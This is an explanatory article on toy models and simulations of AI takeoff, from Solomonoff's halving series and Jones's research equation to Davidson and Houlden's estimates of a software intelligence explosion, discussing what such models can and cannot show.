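# Toy models and simulations of AI takeoff: what they can and cannot show about AI risk

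## What is a toy model of AI takeoff, and what can it be used for?

A toy model of AI takeoff is a small set of equations, or a short computer program, that describes what could happen once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on research and the economy to far exceeding human ability, and most of the models are built to study how fast it would pass. Scientists call a model a "toy" when it keeps a few mechanisms and leaves out the rest, so that people can see how those few interact. The philosopher Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that speed matters because AI that accelerates AI research may push capabilities ahead of safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond.

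One of the oldest examples concerns computer hardware. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of designing faster computers and need two years for the first doubling of computer speed. They run on the computers they design, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so after four years the model has gone through infinitely many doublings and its computers are infinitely fast. The series is Ord's retelling of an argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

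The mechanism is a feedback loop in which faster computers make faster researchers, who make faster computers. The assumptions are that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, that nothing except thinking takes time, and that no physical limit intervenes. Under these assumptions, simple arithmetic shows that computer speed becomes infinite. The assumptions clearly fail at some point, since after twenty doublings the researchers would have about one minute to finish the next one, including manufacturing. Ord adds that Moore's Law, the long and regular improvement in computer chips, has needed ever more researchers and capital to keep going.

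Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid near that point. The modeller claims only that, for some stretch before the breakdown, the curve describes progress better than an equally simple alternative would.

Solomonoff's own version has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then *dc/dt = R·x*, which turns a rate of spending *R* into artificial researchers, and *d(ln x)/dt = k·c*, which makes the percentage growth of *x* proportional to the number of researchers. He set *k* so that a community of size 1 would double *x* every four years. In this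 model *c* reaches infinity for any positive rate of spending. With *R* = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices, it takes 4.62 years by his figures. A tenth of that spending gives 11.11 years and a hundredth gives 21.51. (Solving the equations exactly brings each date forward by about a tenth of a year.)

The idea of such a loop goes back two decades further. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage and notes that many people have since questioned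 that conclusion. Good didn't specify how much better each new machine would be or how much work designing it would take. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the key premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Modellers test Good's conclusion by writing premises like this one as equations and working out what follows.

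### Terms, equations and programs

Many recent models focus on software rather than chips. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that keeps the same chips but halves the computation its algorithms need therefore gains as much effective compute as one that doubles its number of chips.

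AI labour enters the model in the same way. Ord defines it as the computing power devoted to research times the efficiency of the AI that runs on it, so each gain in efficiency adds researchers who look for the next one. He points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour or efficiency rather than, strictly speaking, intelligence, because the simulated researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since real systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

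Two further terms describe the links between quantities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of research progress to research labour is 0.5, one percent more researchers produce half a percent more progress. The functional form is the type of equation a modeller chooses for the link, as distinct from the numbers in it. One modeller may assume that each extra percent of labour always adds the same half percent, and another that the effect shrinks as labour becomes abundant. Both equations can fit the same historical records but give different predictions for conditions outside those records, which would almost by definition include a takeoff.

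If a model has one or two convenient equations, the modeller can solve it on paper by deriving a formula for the outcome. The four-year sum is an example. Models with many interacting quantities, random events or "if this, then that" rules seldom have such a formula, so the modeller simulates them instead. A program takes the starting values, calculates how they change over a short interval, adds the changes and repeats.

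*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav (2020), describes a small example. The program builds a landscape in which each point represents a possible algorithm and the point's height represents that algorithm's problem-solving power. It generates the heights with a computer-graphics technique made for drawing artificial mountain ranges. The simulated AI starts at a random point. At each step its resources grow by 0.1 percent, it moves to a higher neighbouring point if it finds one, and it then searches the surrounding region and moves to the highest point there. A more capable AI searches a larger region. niplav ran 2,048 steps on each of 14 landscapes. In nine of the runs, capability jumped abruptly at least once after the first step, and in one run a single jump multiplied it by about sixteen.

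### Showing that something can happen, or need not

People use these models to show that an outcome is possible, to refute a claim that an outcome must happen, to find which inputs matter, and to forecast. Only forecasting requires the sizes and dates in the model to match the real world.

A possibility result needs a valid derivation and assumptions that could all hold together. The usual example outside AI is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) describes the version with two kinds of coins on an eight-by-eight grid. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply divided neighbourhoods emerge, even though the rule requires only a third of a coin's neighbours to match it. Sugden got the same result with a computer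 program.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call the benefit of such models "how-possibly" understanding. Schelling's grid explains how segregation could arise among people without strongly racist attitudes. It does not establish that Chicago's segregation arose that way. That would take a "how-actually" explanation, which has to be at least approximately true of Chicago. niplav's landscapes give how-possibly understanding of sudden jumps, and niplav claims little more for them. Real algorithms do not form a tidy grid, the heights lie too close together, and there were only fourteen runs. niplav thinks the main advantage is that sceptics now have concrete assumptions to dispute and code to alter.

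Any consistent fantasy is possible in some sense, so a model needs to do more than show that an outcome is possible to deserve attention. For Sugden, it must also be credible. He regards an economic model as an invented world parallel to the real one, rather than a simplified picture of it, and thinks only inductive inference can carry a conclusion from one to the other. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, writes that this inference rests on "some significant similarity" between the two worlds. The model's assumptions must agree with one another and also "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world", as Sugden puts it in a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *INTRODUCTION ON MODELING*.

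Sugden's other case, George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, helps in interpreting extreme outputs. Sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. At any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so if quality is spread evenly from zero, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner. Buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so the average car is worth ¾*p* to them, which is less than the price, and nobody buys. People do buy used cars in reality, but economists still learned from Akerlof that hidden information lowers the quality of what people trade. The collapse of trade in the model is the pure form of that tendency, and the infinity in Solomonoff's model can likewise be read as the pure form of a tendency to accelerate.

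Akerlof and Schelling each proposed a cause for a pattern they took to be familiar. A takeoff modeller instead starts from a cause, AI that does AI research, and argues for a resulting pattern that nobody has yet seen in full. The conclusion depends more on the model, because there is no known outcome to check it against.

Refuting a claim that something must happen is easier. A critic needs only one case where the claim's premises hold and its conclusion fails, and the case need not be realistic. The halving series becomes such a case if we change one assumption, so that each doubling of speed needs twice as much thinking as the one before because the easy ideas are found first. Researchers who are twice as fast then face twice the work, so every doubling takes two years. Each machine still designs a better successor, as Good supposed, but the doublings never come faster. If the thinking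 needed triples each time, the doublings take 2 years, then 3, then 4½.

Yudkowsky, who defends the prospect of an explosion, also describes a harsher case that he calls an intelligence fizzle, in which an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in improving itself gains only the logarithm of *w*. With 1,000 units of work (and natural logarithms), the return is 6.908. Reinvesting that return raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In a fizzle, each unit of reinvested improvement returns less than one new unit. Returns slightly above one give what he calls combustion, roughly the steady growth of the world economy, and returns far above one give the explosion. Good's premises are compatible with all three, so "unquestionably" was too strong, but this does not make an explosion less likely.

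### Finding the inputs that matter

To find out which inputs affect a result most, a modeller changes them one at a time. In the case where Solomonoff's community reaches infinity after 11 years, halving the rate of spending delays this to 13.8 years. Halving *k* instead, so that a community of a given size takes eight years rather than four to double the computing power a dollar buys, delays it to 17.2 years. Research productivity therefore affects the date more than spending does in this case, though neither change prevents the infinity. Such a ranking can be informative even if every date is wrong, provided it holds when the modeller varies the assumptions made only for convenience.

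Robustness analysis, which the biologist Richard Levins proposed in the 1960s for population biology, is meant to check this. One or more modellers build several models that share a mechanism but simplify it in different ways, and place more trust in the results that the models have in common. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later expressed such findings as conditionals, in which the result follows if the shared mechanism operates and nothing interferes.

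The roboticist Hans Moravec did something close to this with the halving series, as Ord recounts. Moravec dropped the assumption that each generation of computers is twice as fast as the last. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations still fit into a finite time, about 3.3 years when the first takes two. If it is only *n* times as fast, they do not. The thousandth generation then arrives after about 15 years and the millionth after about 29, and the total time grows without limit. The model therefore still produces an explosion when the assumed progress is much slower, but only down to a threshold.

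Agreement between models is much weaker evidence when they all share the doubtful assumption. Every variant of the series above assumes that only thinking takes time. If each generation also needed three months in a factory, however fast its designers worked, none of the variants would reach infinity in a finite time.

### Forecasting

Yudkowsky describes a successful forecast of this kind. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first human-made nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite bricks. Fermi had calculated that the pile would begin to sustain its own reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. When the reactor ran, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the output doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed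 neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could tell the two situations apart in advance because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands algorithms for thinking nearly so well, and he hopes only to answer coarser questions, such as whether self-improvement would sustain itself at all.

Reutlinger and colleagues make a related distinction between "embedded" and "autonomous" toy models in general. A model of the Earth and the Sun that omits every other planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, so an astronomer can use that theory to add the other planets and correct the orbit. Schelling's grid is autonomous because it has no well-confirmed theory behind it. Takeoff models are also autonomous. Their builders borrow equations from the economics of growth, but they have no tested theory of AI research from which to work out how far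 an omitted factor would shift the date.

In Solomonoff's own forecast, changing the guessed inputs moves the date without affecting the logic of the loop. He guessed that hardware matching one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough on his estimate to match the computer science community, would then have cost 100 billion. With costs halving every four years, the price would fall to about 100 million dollars in forty years, and spending ten million a year from then on would bring the infinity point some 11 years later, in the mid-2030s. In an afterthought to the article, he conceded that his figure for the brain might be three to ten times too low. At his own rate of decline in costs, that correction alone would delay the start by six to thirteen years, though he thought an opposite error in the size of machine required might cancel it.

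More detail can make a model more realistic but harder to grasp. Reutlinger and colleagues cite the sociologist Peter Hedström's simulation of unemployment in Stockholm, which has 87,924 agents and draws their characteristics from demographic data. It resembles its subject far more closely than Schelling's grid does, but it is too complicated for a researcher to grasp as a whole, and Reutlinger and colleagues consider that grasp necessary for understanding.

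### Chameleons

People can also start using a model for a different purpose without saying so. In *Chameleons*, the finance scholar Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how a chameleon arises. A theorist first builds a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem to bear some relation to reality and whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers would reject them out of hand. Later, people repeat the conclusion without the assumptions.

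There is nothing wrong with building bookshelf models. Sugden's later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, acknowledges that many modellers see their work as conceptual exploration, a contribution to explanatory theories that may come later. But a passage by Pfleiderer, reproduced in *カメレオン* by the economics blogger himaginary (2014), describes a theoretical model as "nothing more than an argument" from assumptions to conclusions. Anyone who wants to use such a model to understand the actual economy must also draw on what they already know about that economy.

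The name "chameleon" fits because an author can offer a model's conclusion as advice and then, when a critic attacks the assumptions, reply that the model was only ever an illustration. Takeoff models can be defended in the same way. Someone who cites the halving series to warn that AI will leave all human researchers behind within four years is making a forecast, as is anyone who plans around the dates in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that rests partly on simulations. The person citing the series needs evidence that each doubling takes no more thought than the last and that the factories can keep up. If they reply that the series only illustrates a possibility, they must also withdraw the claim about four years.

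## How does a feedback loop produce an explosion, steady growth or a stall?

Whether the halving series reaches infinity depends on how much more thinking each doubling needs than the one before. A single equation covers all the cases. In it, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency and starts at 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring *A* by how much training a model needs to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By its figures, this amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure *A* rose from 1 to 700.

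In the simplest feedback loop, progress is proportional to *A*. The equation is *dA/dt = k·A*, where *dA/dt* is the rate at which *A* changes and *k* is a constant. Animal populations grow this way while food is plentiful, and the result is exponential growth. But doubling *A* need not exactly double the pace of progress. It may less than double it, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, or it may more than double it. Economists, Ord explains, usually allow for both by raising *A* to a power, *p*:

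*dA/dt = k·A^p*

(The sign ^ means "to the power of".) Doubling *A* now multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*p*.

The exponent *p* determines whether the doublings speed up. Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2, and the pace is 2^*p* times as high, so the second doubling takes 2/2^*p* times as long as the first. The same ratio holds between each later doubling and the one before it. With *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which gives the halving series. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes equally long, which happens when each needs twice as much thinking as the last. If the thinking needed triples each time, *p* is about 0.42.

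### Solving the equation

To find *A* at any date, we can work out how long each small gain takes. A gain of *dA* takes a time of *dA/(k·A^p)*, and adding up these times from 1 to *A* gives the total time needed to reach *A*. Rearranging the sum gives

*A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)·k·t]^(1/(1 − p))*

for every *p* except 1, and *A(t) = e^(k·t)* for *p* = 1.

If *p* is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and *A* rises as a power of time. With *p* = 0 growth is linear, and with *p* = ½ it follows the square of time. Cunningham and colleagues describe this regime as "fizzling out", though *A* never actually stops growing in it. Only the percentage growth rate falls. If *p* is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If *p* is above 1, then 1 − *p* is negative, so the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at the date

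*t\* = 1/((p − 1)·k)*.

The power outside the bracket is also negative, so *A* goes to infinity as the bracket goes to zero. This is hyperbolic growth. (If *A* starts at some value *A₀* other than 1, the date is *1/((p − 1)·k·A₀^(p − 1))*.)

Suppose *k* is 0.7 per year, so *A* initially doubles about once a year. Three values of the exponent give the following results.

| Years | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.3 |
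|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 16 | 450 |
| 4.76 | 10 | 28 | infinite |

After one year, the highest figure is only 16 percent above the lowest. Less than four years later, the lowest has reached 10 and the highest is infinite.

In practice the early data would be even less informative, because nobody would know *k* in advance either. Someone who believed that *p* was 0.7 could explain a first-year result of 2.19 by setting *k* at 0.886 instead of 0.7. The two accounts would then agree at the start and end of the year and differ by about five percent at six months (1.52 against 1.45), so a modeller would need very precise measurements to tell them apart. Yet when *A* reaches infinity in the faster account, it is only about 15 in the slower one.

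A longer record helps only if the other inputs stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with *A* while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Between 2019 and 2026, AI companies greatly increased their research staff and computing power. *p* can't be inferred from the 700-fold gain alone, because those extra inputs may account for much of it.

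### The exponent and the pace

The exponent determines the type of growth, but how soon anything dramatic happens also depends on *k*. The computer scientist Ed Felten illustrates this for exponential growth on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. His savings grow exponentially at 1 percent interest, but he will never experience a "wealth explosion". A small *k* can also delay an explosion above the threshold. With *p* = 1.3 and *k* = 0.007, growth reaches infinity after 476 years.

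Whether *p* is slightly below or slightly above 1 matters little in the near future, even though economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires *p* to be exactly 1. With *k* = 0.7, exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 give values of about 870, 1,100 and 1,420 after ten years. The curve for 1.01 does go to infinity, but only after 143 years, and long before then *A* would be too large for the equation to still be a good description. Exponents further from 1, such as 0.7 and 1.3, give very different results within the first decade.

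### Where the exponent comes from

So far *p* is just a number that the modeller picks. Many recent models derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe research in general:

*dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* (delta) is a constant for their productivity. The other two symbols stand for effects that slow research.

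The first, *λ* (lambda), is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles the pace of progress, because some repeat each other's work and all need coordinating. With *λ* = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by about 52 percent.

Ideas also get harder to find, and *β* (beta) measures how quickly. If *β* were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With *β* = 0.3, each doubling of *A* cuts that percentage by about a fifth.

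With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exponent has been well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries kept up steady progress by continually adding researchers.

The result changes if technology itself increases the number of researchers. Ord recounts that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer looked at the last million years of human history and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. This loop makes both population and technology grow hyperbolically. But world population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed as richer families had fewer children, so better technology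 no longer meant faster population growth.

In AI research the loop could close again, and much faster. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each of them is as good at it as a human. All the labour in Jones's equation is then AI labour, so *L = C·A*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

*dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1 − β) = (δ·C^λ)·A^(1 + λ − β)*.

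If computing power stays fixed, the part in brackets is a constant, and the equation is the one we started with. The exponent is

*p = 1 + λ − β*.

The formula combines two opposing effects. When efficiency rises by one percent, the same chips can run one percent more AI researchers, which raises the percentage growth rate of efficiency by *λ* percent. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers that growth rate by *β* percent. The growth rate therefore rises if *λ* is larger than *β*, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if *λ* is smaller. The table's three columns would follow from *λ* = 0.6 with *β* at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

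In this model, computing power affects the date but not the type of growth. In the fastest column, a laboratory that began with twice as many chips would have a *k* about 1.5 times as large, and the infinity would come after 3.1 years rather than 4.8. In the slowest column, doubling the chips would also speed up progress at first, but the growth rate would still decline from then on.

Many papers state the condition in terms of the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To relate *r* to the two drags, suppose research effort and technology both grow at steady rates. Each doubling of *L* would by itself multiply the growth rate of *A* by 2^*λ*. *A* must double *λ/β* times to cancel this and keep its growth rate constant. So *r = λ/β*, which is above 1 exactly when *λ* is larger than *β* and *p* is above 1.

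The two numbers are otherwise different, but they are easy to confuse because Ord and some other writers use the letter *r* for the exponent. They are linked by *p − 1 = β·(r − 1)*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.3, for example, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.3. Halving both *λ* and *β* leaves *r* at 2 but lowers *p* to 1.15, and with *k* = 0.7 the infinity comes after 9.5 years instead of 4.76. An estimate of *r*, which is a central input to simulations of self-improving software, therefore determines which regime applies but not when the infinity comes.

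Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition so that it doesn't require a power law or AI labour proportional to *A*. In their baseline model, efficiency raises AI capabilities, and capabilities raise the pace of algorithmic progress. They multiply the elasticities along this loop and add the direct effect of *A* on its own progress, which is 1 − *β* in Jones's equation. Growth accelerates only if the total exceeds 1. Suppose one percent more efficiency gives 0.5 percent more capability, one percent more capability speeds up progress by 0.6 percent, and the direct effect is 0.5. The loop contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total is 0.8 and growth slows, even though AI contributes to its own improvement.

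In the slowest column of the table, AI does all the research from the first day, yet its growth rate falls from 70 percent a year at the start to 35 percent by the time *A* reaches 10. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for acceleration in this case, though Cunningham and colleagues write that some people have treated it as sufficient.

### Bostrom's ratio

Before modellers borrowed Jones's equation, many discussions of takeoff relied on a looser formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The formula sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom argued that optimization power would rise once the system passed a "crossover", the point after which it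 contributes most of the effort itself. He also thought that recalcitrance might well fall. He concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, rather than decades.

*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, describes the formula as true by definition. Any speed of progress equals some effort divided by some difficulty, so the formula predicts nothing until someone specifies how effort and difficulty change as the system improves. The post's writer doubts that crossover is close and uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, this loop has an elasticity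 of about 0.005. In a comment, the writer calls Bostrom's arguments "too qualitative" to distinguish AI from other technologies whose products help to improve them.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns the ratio into equations that can be solved. He assumes that a system's contribution to its own improvement rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, the exponent is 1 and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, the exponent is 0 and growth is linear. More generally, if recalcitrance rises as intelligence to the power *q*, the exponent is 1 − *q*, so intelligence reaches infinity in finite time only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

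Benthall's claim that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of recalcitrance rising with intelligence seems too strong. According to the reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom expects diminishing returns eventually for several routes to greater intelligence, including brain emulation. But Benthall is right that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. Units matter because a quantity that grows exponentially grows linearly when measured by its logarithm. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, "exponential" and "linear" growth can describe the same future. Models of algorithmic efficiency avoid this problem because they measure *A* by computing power.

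*Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), by the blogger SDM, applies the ratio to a dispute about whether takeoff would begin abruptly. SDM follows Bostrom in treating computing speed, which has grown exponentially, as a stand-in for intelligence, *I*. If the outside world has applied a constant effort *c*, then recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/*I*, and *dI/dt = c·I*. Once the system can also work on itself, the effort becomes *c + I*, so *dI/dt = (c + I)·I*. The *I*² term soon outgrows the *c·I* term, so the exponent is effectively 2 and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

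In Bostrom's version, as SDM presents it, the switch between the two equations happens all at once when the first human-level AI arrives. SDM makes the switch gradual. Only a fraction *f* of the system's intelligence contributes to improving the system, so *dI/dt = (c + f·I)·I*, and *f* rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as *I* increases. One setting controls how steep the curve is, from almost flat to a sudden step.

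With a gentler curve, growth departs from the old trend earlier and more smoothly. In one comparison, the gradual version reached the human level at time 1.5 and the abrupt version reached it after time 2. SDM also scaled one pair of runs to the world economy, which currently doubles about every 23 years. The gradual version had doublings of nine years, four years and then about one year. The abrupt version had two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. SDM calls the scaling irresponsible and says that these were the second set of inputs tried, so the specific years mean little. The runs do show that a gradual start can give more warning and still make the explosion happen sooner.

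But SDM's gradual start can't prevent the explosion. The exponent ends up at 2 no matter how smoothly *f* rises, because the model borrows the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. That assumption comes from treating the effort behind faster chips as constant, although the industry needed ever more researchers and capital. In Jones's terms, an exponent of 2 means *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0, so researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. Including the historical growth in effort in the ratio gives a lower exponent, which may or may not still be above 1.

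### Roth's model and the capital it left out

The computer scientist Aaron Roth used a similarly simple model to argue for the opposite conclusion. In his model, the total research done so far, *R*, grows at a rate equal to the system's current intelligence, *I*, so *dR/dt = I*. Intelligence depends on accumulated research as *I = R^a*. Roth treated *a* = 1 as the case without diminishing returns, and smaller values as the realistic ones.

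With *a* = 1, intelligence doubles at every step of Roth's simulation, and after 1,000 steps it is a number with more than 300 digits. With *a* = ⅔ it grows as the square of time, with *a* = ½ it grows linearly, and with *a* = ⅓ its growth slows. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million steps. Roth concluded that exponential growth depends on AI research being one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. He noted in a postscript that if *a* is above 1, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

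His *a* is the same quantity as *r*, the number of times intelligence doubles when cumulative research doubles. His result is therefore the familiar condition that *r* must be above 1 for acceleration, and he is pessimistic because he treats 1 as the natural maximum. With *a* = 1, each extra unit of research adds the same fixed amount to intelligence. Someone replying to his post disputed that maximum, arguing that a trick more often improves efficiency by a percentage, say 10 percent, than by a fixed amount. If every trick did so, a steady supply of them would make efficiency grow exponentially without any feedback loop.

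The reply also gave semiconductors as an example in which output has grown faster than investment in research, so that *a* appears to be above 1. This is consistent with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the exponent for semiconductors is well below 1, because their figure assumes a fixed number of researchers. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, for example, a fixed research staff gives an exponent of 0.5, and progress slows. But *r* is 2, so progress would accelerate if the industry's products could do the research. An explosion is therefore possible even with diminishing returns in Roth's everyday sense, where each discovery is harder than the last, unless returns diminish fast enough to push *r* below 1.

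The reply's other objection was that Roth had assumed fixed capital. His system gets smarter but never gets more computers to run on. In standard growth models, output depends on both capital and technology, and people can invest part of it in more capital. Suppose, then, that the system has *K* computers, and that both research and the building of new computers proceed at a rate of *K·R^a*. In suitable units *K* then grows in step with *R*, and we can write *R* for both:

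*dR/dt = R·R^a = R^(1 + a)*

The exponent is above 1 for any positive *a*, however severe the diminishing returns. With *a* = ½ and *R* starting at 1, Roth's system only doubles its intelligence by time 2, but if capital grows, research and intelligence are both infinite by then.

Roth's model therefore describes a software intelligence explosion, with hardware held fixed, and we can learn little from it about an economy in which AI also builds its own chips and factories. The reply conceded that this broader kind of explosion might take years rather than weeks, since someone or something has to build the machines and extract the raw materials.

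## What goes into a simulation of self-improving software, and what comes out?

The returns to research determine whether self-improving software would speed up or slow down, but a modeller needs more numbers to estimate how far it would get in a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate those numbers for one scenario. They assume an AI company develops AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They also assume that the company's computing power then stays fixed, and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety, assess legal risk or let humans catch up. Fixing computing power biases the results towards slower progress, since companies would probably keep adding chips, while leaving out pauses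 biases them towards faster progress.

The simulation builds on a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote for the research group Forethought. In the toy model, AI systems write papers that reduce the computing power needed to run them but don't make them more capable. One system writes one paper a month, and after two papers the company can run two systems on the same chips. If each doubling of efficiency requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, slowing down as in the halving series. If each requires only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then 1.125 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

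With returns to research of *r*, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, and twice as many AI systems are available to do it. If the systems never duplicate each other's efforts, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

Davidson and Houlden do allow for duplicated effort, with an exponent of 0.6, and they assume that labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives 0.3, which plays the part of *λ* in Jones's equation. (Their paper calls this number *p*, but it is not the growth exponent.) Each doubling then takes 2^(*λ*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month and *r* stays constant, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take this many months:

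| *r* | No duplicated effort (*λ* = 1) | *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.6 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

A low *λ* makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. With *λ* at 0.3, raising *r* from 1 to 1.2 shortens ten doublings by only six weeks. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the 0.6 figure, so they let *λ* range from 0.15 to 0.6.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. In a Forethought example with no duplicated effort and *r* at 0.7, five successive doublings of software take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Davidson and Eth very roughly compare this to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems in 2025 from all sources, including more and better chips.

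### The speed at the start

Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Most of the evidence is opinion. Five AI researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software alone, because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. When the researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and more use of small experiments, the equivalent figure was 28. *AI 2027* derives a speed-up of 21 from researchers' estimate that they would work 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, along with a few other assumptions.

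Davidson and Houlden also use their own equation to calculate how much progress speeds up. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, and together they make progress 15 times as fast. This is hardly independent evidence, because the exponents are guesses too.

Nearly all of these figures are above 8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would have sped up research and made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

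### The returns to research

The estimate of *r* starts from a measurement by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch compared growth in the number of image-recognition researchers with growth in the efficiency of training image-recognition programs, and found that each doubling of research effort went with about 1.4 doublings of efficiency. Forethought gives a wide uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

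Davidson and Houlden then adjust the 1.4 in five steps to fit their scenario:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, studies of human productivity by 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques add further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
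| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 | Two estimates of how fast training efficiency doubles, 9 months and 16 months |
| Returns get worse between now and full automation | 1.2 | An assumed steady decline towards the limits of software |

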